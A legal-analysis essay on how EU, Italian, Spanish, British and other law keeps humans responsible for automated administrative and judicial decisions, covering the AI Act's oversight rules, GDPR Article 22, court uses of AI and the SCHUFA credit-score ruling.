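The Italian legislature first adopted the principle in the public contracts code of 2023. Article 30 requires contracting authorities to automate their activities where possible, including with AI. When they do, it requires the same human contribution, in a rule the drafters took almost word for word from the judges. Authorities must also secure access to the source code of the systems they buy and publish a list of those they use. A company that loses a tender can therefore find out whether software scored its bid and ask who could have corrected the score.

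Law 132 of September 2025, Italy's general law on AI, extended the idea to the whole administration. Under article 14, authorities use AI as a tool to support their decisions and must respect the autonomy and decision-making power of "the person", who remains solely responsible for decisions and procedures that involve AI. Article 15 sets a similar but more strongly worded rule for judges.

Article 14 settles some of what the case law left open. Because AI may only support the decision, an official has to take it, and it is unlawful to let an AI system issue rulings by itself, even if somebody could later overturn them. The article applies to every kind of power, including bound decisions as well as those on hardship or child protection. This brings ordinary Italian law close to Gallone's position, though a later parliament can amend the article.

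The law covers less software than the case law does. It adopts the AI Act's definition of an AI system, and the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A program that ranks teachers and fills posts in order probably falls outside that definition, and so does the bus pass program. The teachers whose lawsuits produced the principle would still have to rely on the Council of State's judgments.

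Making one person solely responsible stops officials from blaming the machine, as McCann feared they would. But the person who signs may have had no say in buying the system and no way to check it. The drafters probably meant only that neither the software nor its supplier can count as the author of a ruling. They also required authorities to train their staff, but within existing budgets, which makes it less likely that the responsible person will have time to do more than sign.

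An early judgment under the new law concerns a lawyer, but it shows how Italian courts may treat such a signature. In October 2025 the regional court in Milan rejected an appeal on behalf of a secondary school pupil who had to repeat a year. The lawyer had cited precedents that were actually about building permits, reception centres and public employees' pay, and he admitted that he had found them with AI tools. Rossa quotes the court's view that a signature makes the signatory responsible, whether he wrote the text himself or left it to assistants or to AI. The court referred the lawyer to his professional body. If courts applied the same reasoning to officials, a department head could not excuse an unlawful ruling by saying she had trusted the draft.

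### Human oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which are subject to its strictest rules short of a ban. These include systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Others are used in education, employment, policing, migration and the courts.

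Article 14 applies to the design of the system, for which the provider, usually the developer, is responsible. The provider must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough scrutiny;
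- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A social services department, for example, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people that it uses the system in making decisions about them. A public authority generally has to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and the assessment must cover how the authority will organise human oversight.

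These duties are more concrete than the data protection guidelines. An employee could cite article 26 of the AI Act if her department expected her to supervise a system that nobody had taught her to understand. But article 14 requires only that people can override an output, not that they take each decision. A welfare office might satisfy it by having a supervisor watch the overall results of a high-risk system that issues rulings on housing benefit, and step in when something looks wrong. Article 22 of the data protection regulation would still require a legal basis for those rulings, and it determines, with its exceptions, whether somebody must look at the individual case, so the two articles have to be read together.

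Ponce Solé observes that the AI Act does not use the distinction between bound and discretionary powers. The Act classifies systems by their area of use and the risk they pose. An AI system that checks whether someone meets fixed conditions for a disability benefit is high-risk, although the office has no discretion over the outcome. A system that chose the playground site would not be high-risk, although that choice is discretionary. This makes sense for a law that regulates products across a single market, because banks and employers use the same systems as ministries, and a bank has no discretionary powers in the administrative law sense.

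The Act gives no guidance, however, on which decisions to reserve for humans, which is the main question for anyone who defends a reservation. According to its preamble, classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other EU or national law. The German parliament can therefore keep its rule that a machine may not exercise discretion, and Spain could adopt the one Ponce Solé proposes.

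The classification also fits the recurring examples badly. The plumber's request is probably not high-risk, since cancelling a tax debt is not a decision on a public benefit in the ordinary sense, and the preamble keeps tax offices' administrative procedures out of the law enforcement category. The child's case is doubtful. Few public decisions are more serious than removing a girl from her parents, but a score that helps a department decide whether to do so does not measure her eligibility for a service. A court or the European Commission could read "services" broadly enough to include it, but the wording does not make this certain. A system in a listed area is exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares an assessment, but the exemption does not cover systems that profile people. A score about a particular family would count as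 profiling, so the department could not use the exemption.

### Two people for a face

The Act comes closest to a reservation of humanity in its rules on remote biometric identification, which is the recognition of people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Article 14 prohibits a deployer from acting on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the only rule in the Act that specifies how many people must be involved.

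The word "separately" is important. If each of two officers missed one false match in ten, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only one in a hundred. But they look at the same two photographs, which a machine has already identified as a match, and a resemblance that fools one is likely to fool the other. The second check will therefore help less than it would if their mistakes were independent, though it is probably still worth having.

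The rule also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large gap, because authorities are most likely to use the technology in these fields. Other provisions partly close it for the police, who may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone solely because a system has identified that person, whether from live images or recordings. These provisions reserve a role for people however good the software is, but the police can satisfy them by having some other ground for the decision, and two people need not look at the match.

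### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people the right, after a decision, to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer has based the decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

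Unlike Article 22, this right also covers assisted decisions. If an official stopped someone's housing benefit after reading a risk score, that person could ask how much the score had counted. An official who had simply followed the score would have to admit it or give a misleading answer. The right therefore puts some pressure on officials to form their own view, but only if people ask.

Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, and the data protection regulation provides one for fully automated decisions. In a case decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula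 would not be enough. This standard is hard to meet for systems whose makers cannot fully trace how they reach a result. It also goes further than the AI Act, which requires an explanation of the system's role rather than its reasoning.

### Later dates for high-risk systems

These rules on high-risk systems should have applied from August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days before that date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives as reasons that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies responsible for supervision and checks. It came into force on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes. The new dates are:

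| Systems | High-risk duties apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Stand-alone systems in the listed areas, such as benefits, education, employment and migration | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2028 |

According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay covers deployers as well as providers. Until December 2027, therefore, the AI Act does not require a welfare office to appoint competent people to oversee its eligibility system, and the right to an explanation is unlikely to be much use. The ban on police decisions based solely on live biometric identification is in the Act's chapter on prohibited practices, which has applied since February 2025.

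The 2024 Act exempted high-risk systems that were in use before the duties began, unless somebody changed their design significantly afterwards, but set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for those intended for public authorities. The Omnibus keeps a grace period for existing systems and, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, clarifies which of them benefit. A department that installs a system in 2027 may therefore use it for several years before the Act requires any human oversight of it. This rewards buying early, although caution would favour waiting.

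The Omnibus kept the idea of human oversight but weakened a duty that supports it. Since 2025, every organisation using AI had had to ensure that its staff knew enough about it. Now it only has to take measures to help them develop that knowledge. The European Union justified the change by citing the burden on organisations, especially small ones. A stricter duty to appoint competent overseers will apply to high-risk systems from December 2027. The system at the plumber's tax office is probably not high-risk, so only the weaker duty will apply there.

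Another change may help people affected by biased systems by allowing organisations that use AI to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The regulation's preamble mentions tools that assess applications for public permits and licences. Without sensitive data, an official overseeing such a tool could disregard an output that looked wrong in one case, but could hardly discover that the tool treated one group of applicants more harshly than another.

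### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a separate proposal of 19 November 2025, also sought to change the data protection rule itself by rewording Article 22. The new text would state when an organisation may decide by machine alone, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to such decisions. It would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken the same decision. According to EDRi (2026), an association of European digital rights groups, the rewording would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, likewise described it as a move away from a general ban.

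The change would have affected public authorities less than banks or insurers. Public authorities rarely rely on the contract exception, and they would still have needed a law that authorised the automated decision and protected the person. But the new wording could have mattered in court. Judges usually read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and they would have had less reason to read a list of permitted cases that way. In Italy, the new wording might also have weakened the basis of the principle of non-exclusivity, which the Council of State had derived from the general rule. Italian courts could still have relied on the principle, because two Italian statutes already included it by then.

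The member states have shown little enthusiasm for changing Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that the compromise text under discussion in the Council, where the governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped the change. In June the Council presidency listed the amendments to the data protection regulation that it was still pursuing, and Article 22 was not among them. Its note, published as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), argues that simplification should not lead to substantive revisions of the regulation's core principles. Governments agreed their position on 21 October, and a summary in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) mentions no change to the rules on automated decisions.

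The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported in October that talks with the European Parliament would begin once its members had agreed on their own position. The Commission's wording could return in those talks, but for now Article 22 remains as it was in 2018.

### The British switch to permission

The United Kingdom kept the data protection regulation, including Article 22, after leaving the EU, and has since gone further than the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the article with four new ones, which have applied since February 2026. An organisation may now take significant decisions by machine alone without meeting one of the three exceptions, provided it has an ordinary lawful basis for using the data and offers safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations,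 obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

A British authority therefore no longer needs a law that specifically authorises the automation, because its general statutory task can be enough. The safeguards now apply to every significant fully automated decision, including those by public authorities, whereas the EU text leaves safeguards for the latter to national law. On paper, a British benefit claimant has a clearer right to human intervention than Article 22 itself gives a claimant in the EU, but can exercise it only after the automated decision.

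The general bar still applies to sensitive data. If a decision rests even partly on health information, a machine may take it alone only with the person's explicit consent, or where the decision is necessary for a contract or authorised by law and there is a substantial public interest. The permissive rules would therefore not cover the plumber's request, because his letter mentions his illness, but they would cover a request from someone who had only lost customers. This distinction is meant to protect private information and has little to do with which of the two more needs a person to consider his case.

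The new law also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which resembles the European regulators' test. But ministers may, with parliament's approval, make regulations specifying which cases count as meaningful. In the EU, if an office relies on a hurried clerk, a court may find that the clerk's involvement was only token. A British minister could remove that risk for a whole class of decisions by specifying that such involvement counts as meaningful.

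None of this changes the English rule against fettering a discretion. A tax office with a statutory discretion to cancel debts could satisfy the data protection rules by offering a human review, but the plumber could still ask a court to annul the refusal because the program had applied a fixed policy and ignored his circumstances. Data protection law in Britain now treats automation as normal, and the limit on automated discretion comes from this doctrine, which English judges developed long before computers.

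## Judicial decisions under the EU AI Act and national law

If the tax office refuses to cancel the plumber's debt, he can challenge the refusal in court. Many people who would let software do much of the tax office's work would still want a human to judge his appeal, and several countries have adopted rules requiring one. The EU AI Act does not go that far, although lawyers often cite it as the source of such a rule for the whole Union.

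### Court systems on the high-risk list

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make an AI system high-risk. Point 8(a) covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and the law and apply the law to a case. It also covers systems intended to be used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. According to Recital 61 in the Act's preamble, these are high-risk when the outcome of the proceedings has legal effects for the parties.

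Because point 8(a) joins these tasks with "and", a supplier might argue that a system is high-risk only if it does all of them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reject this reading, so helping with either interpretation or application is enough. The draft also separates finding legal sources from drawing conclusions from them. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a web page of examples, shows where the line falls:

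| High-risk | Not high-risk |
| --- | --- |
| Drafting judgments, even in small claims | Transcribing hearings |
| Reading the facts of a case and suggesting which precedents apply | Searching for precedents by keyword or area of law |
| Proposing text for repetitive cases from the outcomes of earlier ones | Assigning cases to judges by workload and specialism |

A judge's involvement does not change the classification, so software that drafts a judgment is high-risk even if the judge rewrites half of it. The classification does depend on who uses the system. If the plumber's lawyer used the same program to prepare the appeal, it would not be high-risk under this point, because a lawyer does not act on behalf of the court. In the care case, the point could cover software used by a court-appointed psychologist, but not software used by one the parents hire.

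Under the draft, a program that transcribes a hearing is outside the category, but may enter it if it also picks out the key arguments. Galgani, a specialist in criminal procedure, cites examples like this one in her analysis of Italy's AI law, *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all'IA nel cd. "dominio Giustizia"* (2026), as evidence that nobody can draw a sharp line between tools that affect a judge's thinking and tools that do not. She quotes Margaret Satterthwaite, the United Nations special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, who reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Case assignment is also hard to classify. The draft treats it as administration, yet a court in Warsaw has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether Poland's software for allocating cases is compatible with the right to an independent tribunal.

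The Act leaves a larger gap for ordinary chatbots. A system's classification depends on the purpose its provider intends, and companies do not market general chatbots as aids to judging. A judge who pastes a case file into one and asks who should win is therefore probably not using a high-risk system. However, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider under the Act. This rule could cover a court that adapted a chatbot to draft judgments, but it is doubtful that it would cover a single judge using a private account.

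All of this is provisional. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The duties will not apply until December 2027.

### Recital 61 and the missing prohibition

*Recital 61* also states that AI tools may support the decision-making power of judges but should not replace it, and that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". It adds that the high-risk category should not cover purely ancillary tasks that do not affect justice in individual cases, such as anonymising judgments or communication between staff.

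The recital reads like a reservation of humanity, but recitals explain the articles of a regulation and do not create duties of their own. The Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the provisions that follow it. Article 5, which contains the Act's binding prohibitions, does not forbid replacing a judge with a machine. It does forbid predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of that person, which limits what criminal courts can use, but it does not forbid software that supports a human assessment based on verifiable facts.

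A brochure for a 2025 training course at Italy's highest ordinary court, the Corte di cassazione, states that the Act excludes the automation of final decisions. Gallone (2024) makes a legal argument for this claim in *Riserva di umanità, intelligenza artificiale e funzione giurisdizionale alla luce dell'IA Act*. He concedes that the Act neither forbids nor requires the use of AI to assist judges, and that each member state may choose how much to allow. But because AI systems used by courts are high-risk, people must be able to oversee them and to disregard or reverse their output. He concludes that a fully automated judgment without such oversight would be procedurally defective, and that this sanction makes the reservation of humanity a real rule of procedure.

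His conclusion is narrower than his description of it. A judgment without oversight would be defective, but oversight does not require a person to take each decision. Suppose a member state let software decide claims under 500 euros, with a supervisor who could stop it and a judge who heard any objection. The software would be high-risk, but the state could arguably meet the oversight requirement. Article 22 of the data protection regulation would not rule out the scheme if national law contained suitable safeguards. The recital might persuade the Court of Justice to read the oversight duty more strictly for courts than for welfare offices, but that would be an interpretation of the duty, not a ban.

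The drafters may have left the sentence in the preamble for a constitutional reason. As Gallone notes, the Act regulates AI as a product on the single market, and the EU has traditionally left court procedure to the member states.

### The right to a tribunal

The binding rules on fair trials are more helpful. Article 47 of the EU Charter, which applies when member states implement EU law, and article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights both guarantee a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. Neither article mentions machines, and neither the Court of Justice nor the European Court of Human Rights has yet said whether software could be such a tribunal.

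Gallone argues that both texts assume a human judge. The Strasbourg court tests impartiality partly by asking whether the judge had personal prejudices, and it links public hearings to direct contact between the judge and the parties. He adds that the Italian constitution speaks of judges who win their posts by competition, cannot be removed and obey only the law. He also reports, with some approval, the constitutional lawyer Pizzetti's suggestion that everyone's constitutional right to a "natural judge" could also mean a right to a judge who is not artificial. This reading is ingenious but not very convincing, since the phrase has always meant the court that the law designated before the dispute arose.

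In 1950 the drafters of the European Convention on Human Rights assumed that a tribunal would consist of people. This is weaker evidence than if they had considered the alternative and rejected it. The Strasbourg court's judgment in *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020) is a better basis for arguing that judges must be human. An Icelandic minister had departed from the proper procedure when choosing appeal judges, and the court held that the applicant had not been tried by a tribunal established by law. It reasoned that the very idea of a tribunal implies judges chosen on merit, which includes technical competence and moral integrity. A program might be competent, but it is hard to see what it would mean for a program to have integrity, at least in the sense of being able to resist a minister. The company or ministry that controls its settings can change its behaviour without persuading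 or dismissing anybody.

Even if a tribunal must consist of people, that does not mean people must take every decision. The Strasbourg court has long allowed administrative authorities to impose minor penalties, as long as the person penalised can then have a court examine the case in full. By the same reasoning, software that decides small claims might be acceptable if anyone who lost could have the whole case heard again by a judge. Article 6 would then guarantee access to a human judge, but not a human decision at the first stage. German civil procedure already works roughly like this for undisputed debts. Courts may process applications for payment orders by machine, and a debtor who objects can have the claim decided in ordinary proceedings.

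The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body, took a similar position in its 2018 ethical charter. Under the charter's last principle, courts should tell people when AI has processed their case, and people should have a right to object so that a court hears the case directly. The charter is not binding, and this right, like any review on request, helps only people who use it.

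### Article 15 of Italy's AI law

National statute can settle the matter more simply. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 has been in force since 10 October of that year, and the official text is in Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025). Under article 15, whenever courts use AI in judicial activity, four kinds of decision always remain with the magistrate:

- how to interpret the law;
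- how to apply it;
- how to assess the facts and the evidence;
- whether to adopt a measure, such as a judgment or an order.

In Italy, "magistrate" covers public prosecutors as well as judges, so the reservation also applies to a prosecutor's decision on whether to request a trial. A judge must make the decision even where the statute leaves no discretion.

The list also covers decisions the judge makes before the final judgment. In the plumber's appeal, she must decide whether the medical certificates prove the illness, what "hardship" covers and whether his situation qualifies, and then whether to annul the refusal. If she adopts a program's assessment of the certificates without looking at them, she has not made one of the decisions that article 15 reserves to her, even though she signed the judgment. Article 15 is therefore stricter than rules that only require a person to validate the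 result.

The government's original bill, of May 2024, was stricter. It allowed AI "exclusively" for organising and simplifying judicial work and for research into case law and legal writing. Parliament dropped this restriction. Galgani welcomes the change because she thinks nobody can reliably separate instrumental from decisional tasks, and she expects that a stricter rule would have led judges to use AI without admitting it. She notes that a state could ban AI systems on the courts' own network, but could hardly ban judges' private use of what is freely available online.

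Other Italian scholars still read article 15 as excluding AI altogether from the core of judging. Galgani cites one of them, Grimaldi, and calls this reading utopian. The wording and legislative history support Galgani. Article 15 reserves decisions, not every activity that leads up to them, and a parliament that wanted an absolute bar would have had little reason to delete the word "exclusively". On Galgani's reading, a judge may ask a system how other courts have understood "hardship", as long as the judge then decides for herself.

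Article 15 of Italy's AI law does not set out what happens if a magistrate breaks it. Under Italian civil procedure, a judgment without a judge's signature is void, so a judgment issued by software alone would be too. It is much less clear what a court of appeal should do with a signed judgment whose reasoning came from a chatbot. The party appealing would first have to find out that a chatbot was used, and the article gives them no right to be told.

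Article 3 of the same law provides that the law creates no new obligations for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act, and that courts must interpret it in conformity with the Act. A supplier might therefore argue that article 15 cannot exclude a use that the Act permits. The better view is probably that article 15 regulates what magistrates do, not how companies build products, and that the Act leaves this choice to national law.

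The article also raises a concern about judicial independence. The justice ministry regulates the use of AI for organising court services and simplifying judicial work. Until the AI Act is fully implemented, it also authorises all trials and uses in the ordinary courts, after consulting the national agencies for digital matters and cybersecurity. The postponement of the high-risk duties may therefore prolong the ministry's control over tools that nobody has yet checked against the Act. Galgani objects that the judicial council, which protects judges from the government, has no formal role, and she notes that a draft decree of June 2026 gave it none either. If a ministry supplies the system that suggests how to read a tax statute, the government gains a way to influence judges that it never had through legislation, even if every judge remains free to ignore the suggestions.

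The council has issued recommendations on AI on its own authority. *Ia, banche dati giurisprudenziali, anonimizzazione e tutela del dato* (2026), an article in an Italian journal for magistrates, lists the council's 2025 recommendations and their update of 22 July 2026 among the rules that now guide the courts, alongside guidelines from UNESCO and CEPEJ.

### Spain's automated and assisted acts

Spain's Royal Decree-Law 6/2023 distinguishes automated from assisted acts in the courts. Court systems may act without human involvement in the individual case if the step is procedural or is a simple decision that needs no legal interpretation, such as numbering the pages of a file, checking a representative's authority or declaring a judgment final. Declaring a judgment final has legal effects, because the winner can then enforce it definitively. Spain therefore reserves less to people than Italy's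 article 15 does, if the words "every decision" on applying the law are read literally. The need for legal interpretation is a sensible limit, and Galicia's law uses a similar test.

In an assisted act, the system generates all or part of a draft that can support a judicial decision. The draft becomes a decision only when the judge validates the final text under her own responsibility. The system may produce a draft only at her request, and she must be able to change every word. These conditions protect her if a ministry wants drafts to appear on her screen by default, but they do not protect the parties if she requests a draft before reading the file, since she can validate it unchanged.

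In January 2026, the Spanish judicial council adopted Instruction 2/2026, which deals specifically with the use of AI in the exercise of judicial functions. Galgani contrasts the Spanish council's leading role with the Italian council's absence from the statute. The Spanish council can regulate which tools judges use and under what conditions, but Spanish law forbids it to instruct judges on how to interpret or apply the law, so it could not tell them to follow or reject a tool's output in a case.

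### Colombia's ruling on a judge who used ChatGPT

In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a judge's use of ChatGPT. In January 2023 the judge, in Cartagena, had decided on appeal that a health insurer must exempt an autistic child from certain fees for his treatment. The judge had asked ChatGPT several legal questions, including whether such children are exempt, and reproduced the answers in his ruling. The Constitutional Court found that he had not handed the decision over to the machine or violated the right to due process, because he had used ChatGPT only after reaching and justifying his decision.

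The Constitutional Court still set conditions on judges' use of AI. It reasoned that AI must not replace the judge, that judges who use it must say so and check its output, and that they are responsible for the result. The court ordered the body that administers the judiciary to issue guidance, which it published in December 2024.

The test depends on whether the judge reached a decision before or after consulting the chatbot. This is sensible but hard to apply, because a judge who decides first and one who asks first and then looks for reasons may write identical judgments. The Cartagena judge had been open about his use of ChatGPT, and existing case law already supported the result. In a closer case, a court would have little more than the judge's own account of when she decided. The duty to disclose is therefore the more useful part of the ruling, because the parties can dispute an answer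 they have seen even if nobody can prove how much it influenced the judge.

### China's rule and its warnings about deviation

The Supreme People's Court of China issued opinions on AI in the courts in December 2022. The opinions are closer to the general idea of a reservation of humanity than the EU AI Act is, because they rule out replacing judges however far the technology advances. Judges must make the decisions and bear responsibility for them. They may use AI output only as a reference, and they can refuse AI assistance or stop using it at any time.

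The same document, however, promotes systems that suggest similar cases, help to write judgments and warn when a decision deviates from the usual outcome. Such warnings can catch the inconsistency between panels that Huergo Lora complained of. But they may also reach the judge's supervisors, and her freedom to reject the machine's suggestion then depends on how they treat judges who often trigger warnings. The Chinese opinions forbid the machine to decide cases, but they do not remove the pressure on judges to decide as it predicts. They are also a policy of the highest court, not a statute, so they give no obvious remedy to a person who thinks a judge simply followed the machine's suggestion.

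### UNESCO's guidance for judges

In 2025, UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, published guidelines for the use of AI in courts and tribunals. Like the CEPEJ charter, they are recommendations. They are meant for both individual judges and the courts that buy and run AI systems, which matters because a single judge can rarely find out how a system works.

It followed them in 2026 with a shorter text, *AI Essentials for Judges*, which Galgani quotes at length. The text sorts possible uses into administrative support, document analysis and decision support, without firm boundaries between them. For all three, it maintains that "AI cannot – and should not – replace judges". It argues that AI cannot do so because it is a probabilistic tool and lacks the capacity for nuanced legal reasoning. This argument has become much weaker, since current language models produce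 legal analysis that many lawyers would accept as competent. The reasons why AI should not replace judges concern independence and responsibility. They do not depend on what the models can do, so a judge explaining the rule to a sceptical litigant would do better to rely on them.

### What judges use AI for

Galgani reports that CEPEJ counted 125 digital tools in the judicial systems of Council of Europe states for 2023 and 2024, though not all of them use AI. The tools are used to search and review documents, transcribe and translate, anonymise judgments, sort incoming cases and answer questions from the public. Some also predict outcomes or support decisions. France's Court of Cassation built its own software to pseudonymise judgments after the legislature gave it the task of publishing them as open data. The brochure from Italy's Corte di cassazione lists several uses that help a judge,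 including managing files, scheduling hearings and predictive analyses that suggest possible outcomes.

These figures cover official systems, but judges also use chatbots on their own. In a UNESCO survey published in 2024, 44 per cent of the 563 respondents had used AI tools for their work. The respondents came from 96 countries and included prosecutors and lawyers as well as judges. Only 9 per cent said that their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training. People interested in AI were probably more likely to respond, but the survey predates the much better models of the past two years, so the share today may well be higher.

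Courts have set aside very few judgments because a judge used AI. The clearest case comes from Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, where a criminal judge sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery in June 2025. The written judgment still contained a chatbot's message saying that section four had been rewritten without citations and was ready to copy and paste. In October the appeal court annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial before a different judge. It objected to the delegation itself, because nobody could tell how much of the reasoning was the judge's own.

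Courts have overturned or withdrawn other rulings because of errors that AI introduced. In June 2025 the Court of Appeals of the American state of Georgia, in *Shahid v. Esaam*, vacated an order in a divorce case that relied on nonexistent decisions. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, and the trial judge had signed it. The following month two American federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later told the Senate Judiciary Committee that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service, in the other, and that the drafts had been issued before the usual checks.

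In all of these cases somebody noticed an obvious blunder. A judge who deletes the chatbot's closing remark and checks the citations leaves no trace, even if she never formed a view of her own, so the rate at which courts annul such judgments is weak evidence of how often judges delegate their decisions. It is also harder for parties to check judges than for judges to check lawyers. When an Italian lawyer filed an appeal full of misattributed precedents, the Court of Cassation could check each one, and in February 2026 it declared the appeal inadmissible and ordered the appellant to pay 3,000 euros. A party who suspects that a judge delegated a decision has to persuade another court to look into it.

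### Gallone's proposals for court procedure

Gallone would deal with this by making the machine's contribution part of the trial record. Judges have long searched databases informally, but he thinks AI is different because its output already looks like a decision. The constitution also requires a statute to regulate trials. He writes about Italy's administrative courts, where people challenge the decisions of public authorities, and his proposals add up to the following procedure:

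1. The judge establishes the facts without AI.
2. If she thinks it would help, she issues a formal order that puts a question of law to the system. A party can suggest this but cannot demand it.
3. The system answers in ordinary language and offers several solutions instead of one, possibly ranked by the number of precedents behind each.
4. The answer goes into the file, and the parties comment on it.
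5. The judge decides, and she writes the legal reasoning and the ruling without generative AI.

He compares this to the way Italian judges ascertain foreign law. The judge remains responsible for finding the law but may ask the ministry or experts for information. He rejects other scholars' comparison with the Advocate General, who gives the EU's Court of Justice an independent opinion before it rules. In his view, that comparison would treat the software as a participant in the trial rather than an instrument.

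Several of Gallone's rules are meant to make it easy for judges to disagree with the machine. Departing from its answer would never by itself be a ground of appeal or expose the judge to liability. The judge would not have to explain the departure, because Italian judges need not answer every argument and should not owe the machine's output more of a response than they owe the parties. Spain's Digital Rights Charter has the opposite rule on departures. If judges tend to follow the machine's answer, Gallone's rule is better.

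His treatment of the facts is less consistent. He would not let AI establish them, partly because he thinks machine learning is unsuited to the task and partly because he thinks every case is unique. Yet he would let generative AI draft the factual part of the judgment, subject to the judge's revision. The choice of facts often settles the legal question. If the summary of the plumber's case mentions his flat but omits his three months of illness, the judge can do all the legal reasoning and still reach the wrong result.

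Ranking the solutions by precedent also conflicts with his own warning that a judge who learns that 70 per cent of her colleagues would decide a case one way may simply join them, and that the law could stop developing as a result. A ranked list gives her that information. Listing the solutions without numbers, each with its best arguments, would serve his purpose better, though she would not know how settled the law is.

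The harder problem is that his procedure regulates only the judges who follow it. Issuing an order, filing the AI's answer and inviting comments takes time, while asking a chatbot privately takes a minute and leaves nothing in the record. He suggests disciplinary sanctions for judges who have AI write their legal reasoning, but someone would first have to discover that they had done so. An official route would at least give judges who want help a lawful way to get it, and it would let the plumber respond to the AI's answer before the judge decides. The extra steps are easiest to justify where courts disagree about what the law means, the kind of case he mainly has in mind. They would do little for courts that turn to AI because they have too many routine cases.

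## When assistance becomes the decision

Gallone's procedure for judges, Ponce Solé's rule for administrations and the German test of discretion all let a person decide with a machine's help, so they depend on distinguishing that help from the decision itself. An office that wants to automate has a reason to keep an official at the end of the process and call everything before her signature "support". In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about a private credit score, that this label does not settle whether the machine's output is itself the decision.

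### The credit score in SCHUFA

SCHUFA is a German company that estimates for banks and shops how likely people are to pay their debts. After a lender refused a loan to a person identified in court papers as OQ, OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the score behind the refusal. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to act, so OQ went to court, and the judges in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be a decision under Article 22 of the data protection regulation.

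In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision, although another organisation had turned OQ down. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. The processing was automated, and it was profiling, which means using someone's data automatically to evaluate personal matters such as their health or economic situation. The Court found the effect significant because banks drew "strongly" on the score and refused the loan in almost all cases where it was too low.

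The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the restrictions on automated decisions would not cover SCHUFA's part. OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, which would have made no decision, and the bank could not have given one, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The judges did not define "strongly". A comment on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks behave. Near-automatic refusal is therefore enough to meet the test, but the ruling gives little guidance on an office whose officials follow a score in seven cases out of ten.

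The Court was clearer on safeguards. Article 22 allows automated decisions that a national law authorises, an exception on which public authorities depend. The article does not specify the minimum safeguards for these decisions, so the Court drew them from the preamble. The person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision.

### Austria's scores for jobseekers

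Austria's public employment service began work in 2016 on AMAS, a statistical model that estimated the probability that a jobseeker would be in work for a certain number of days within a certain period. The inputs included age group, sex, education, health impairments, caring duties, previous career and the regional labour market, but not motivation, debts, addiction or housing. The model placed each person in a group with high, medium or low prospects, and the middle group would have received the most support. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people in the lowest group kept access to 90 to 95 per cent of the measures but not to expensive specialised training.

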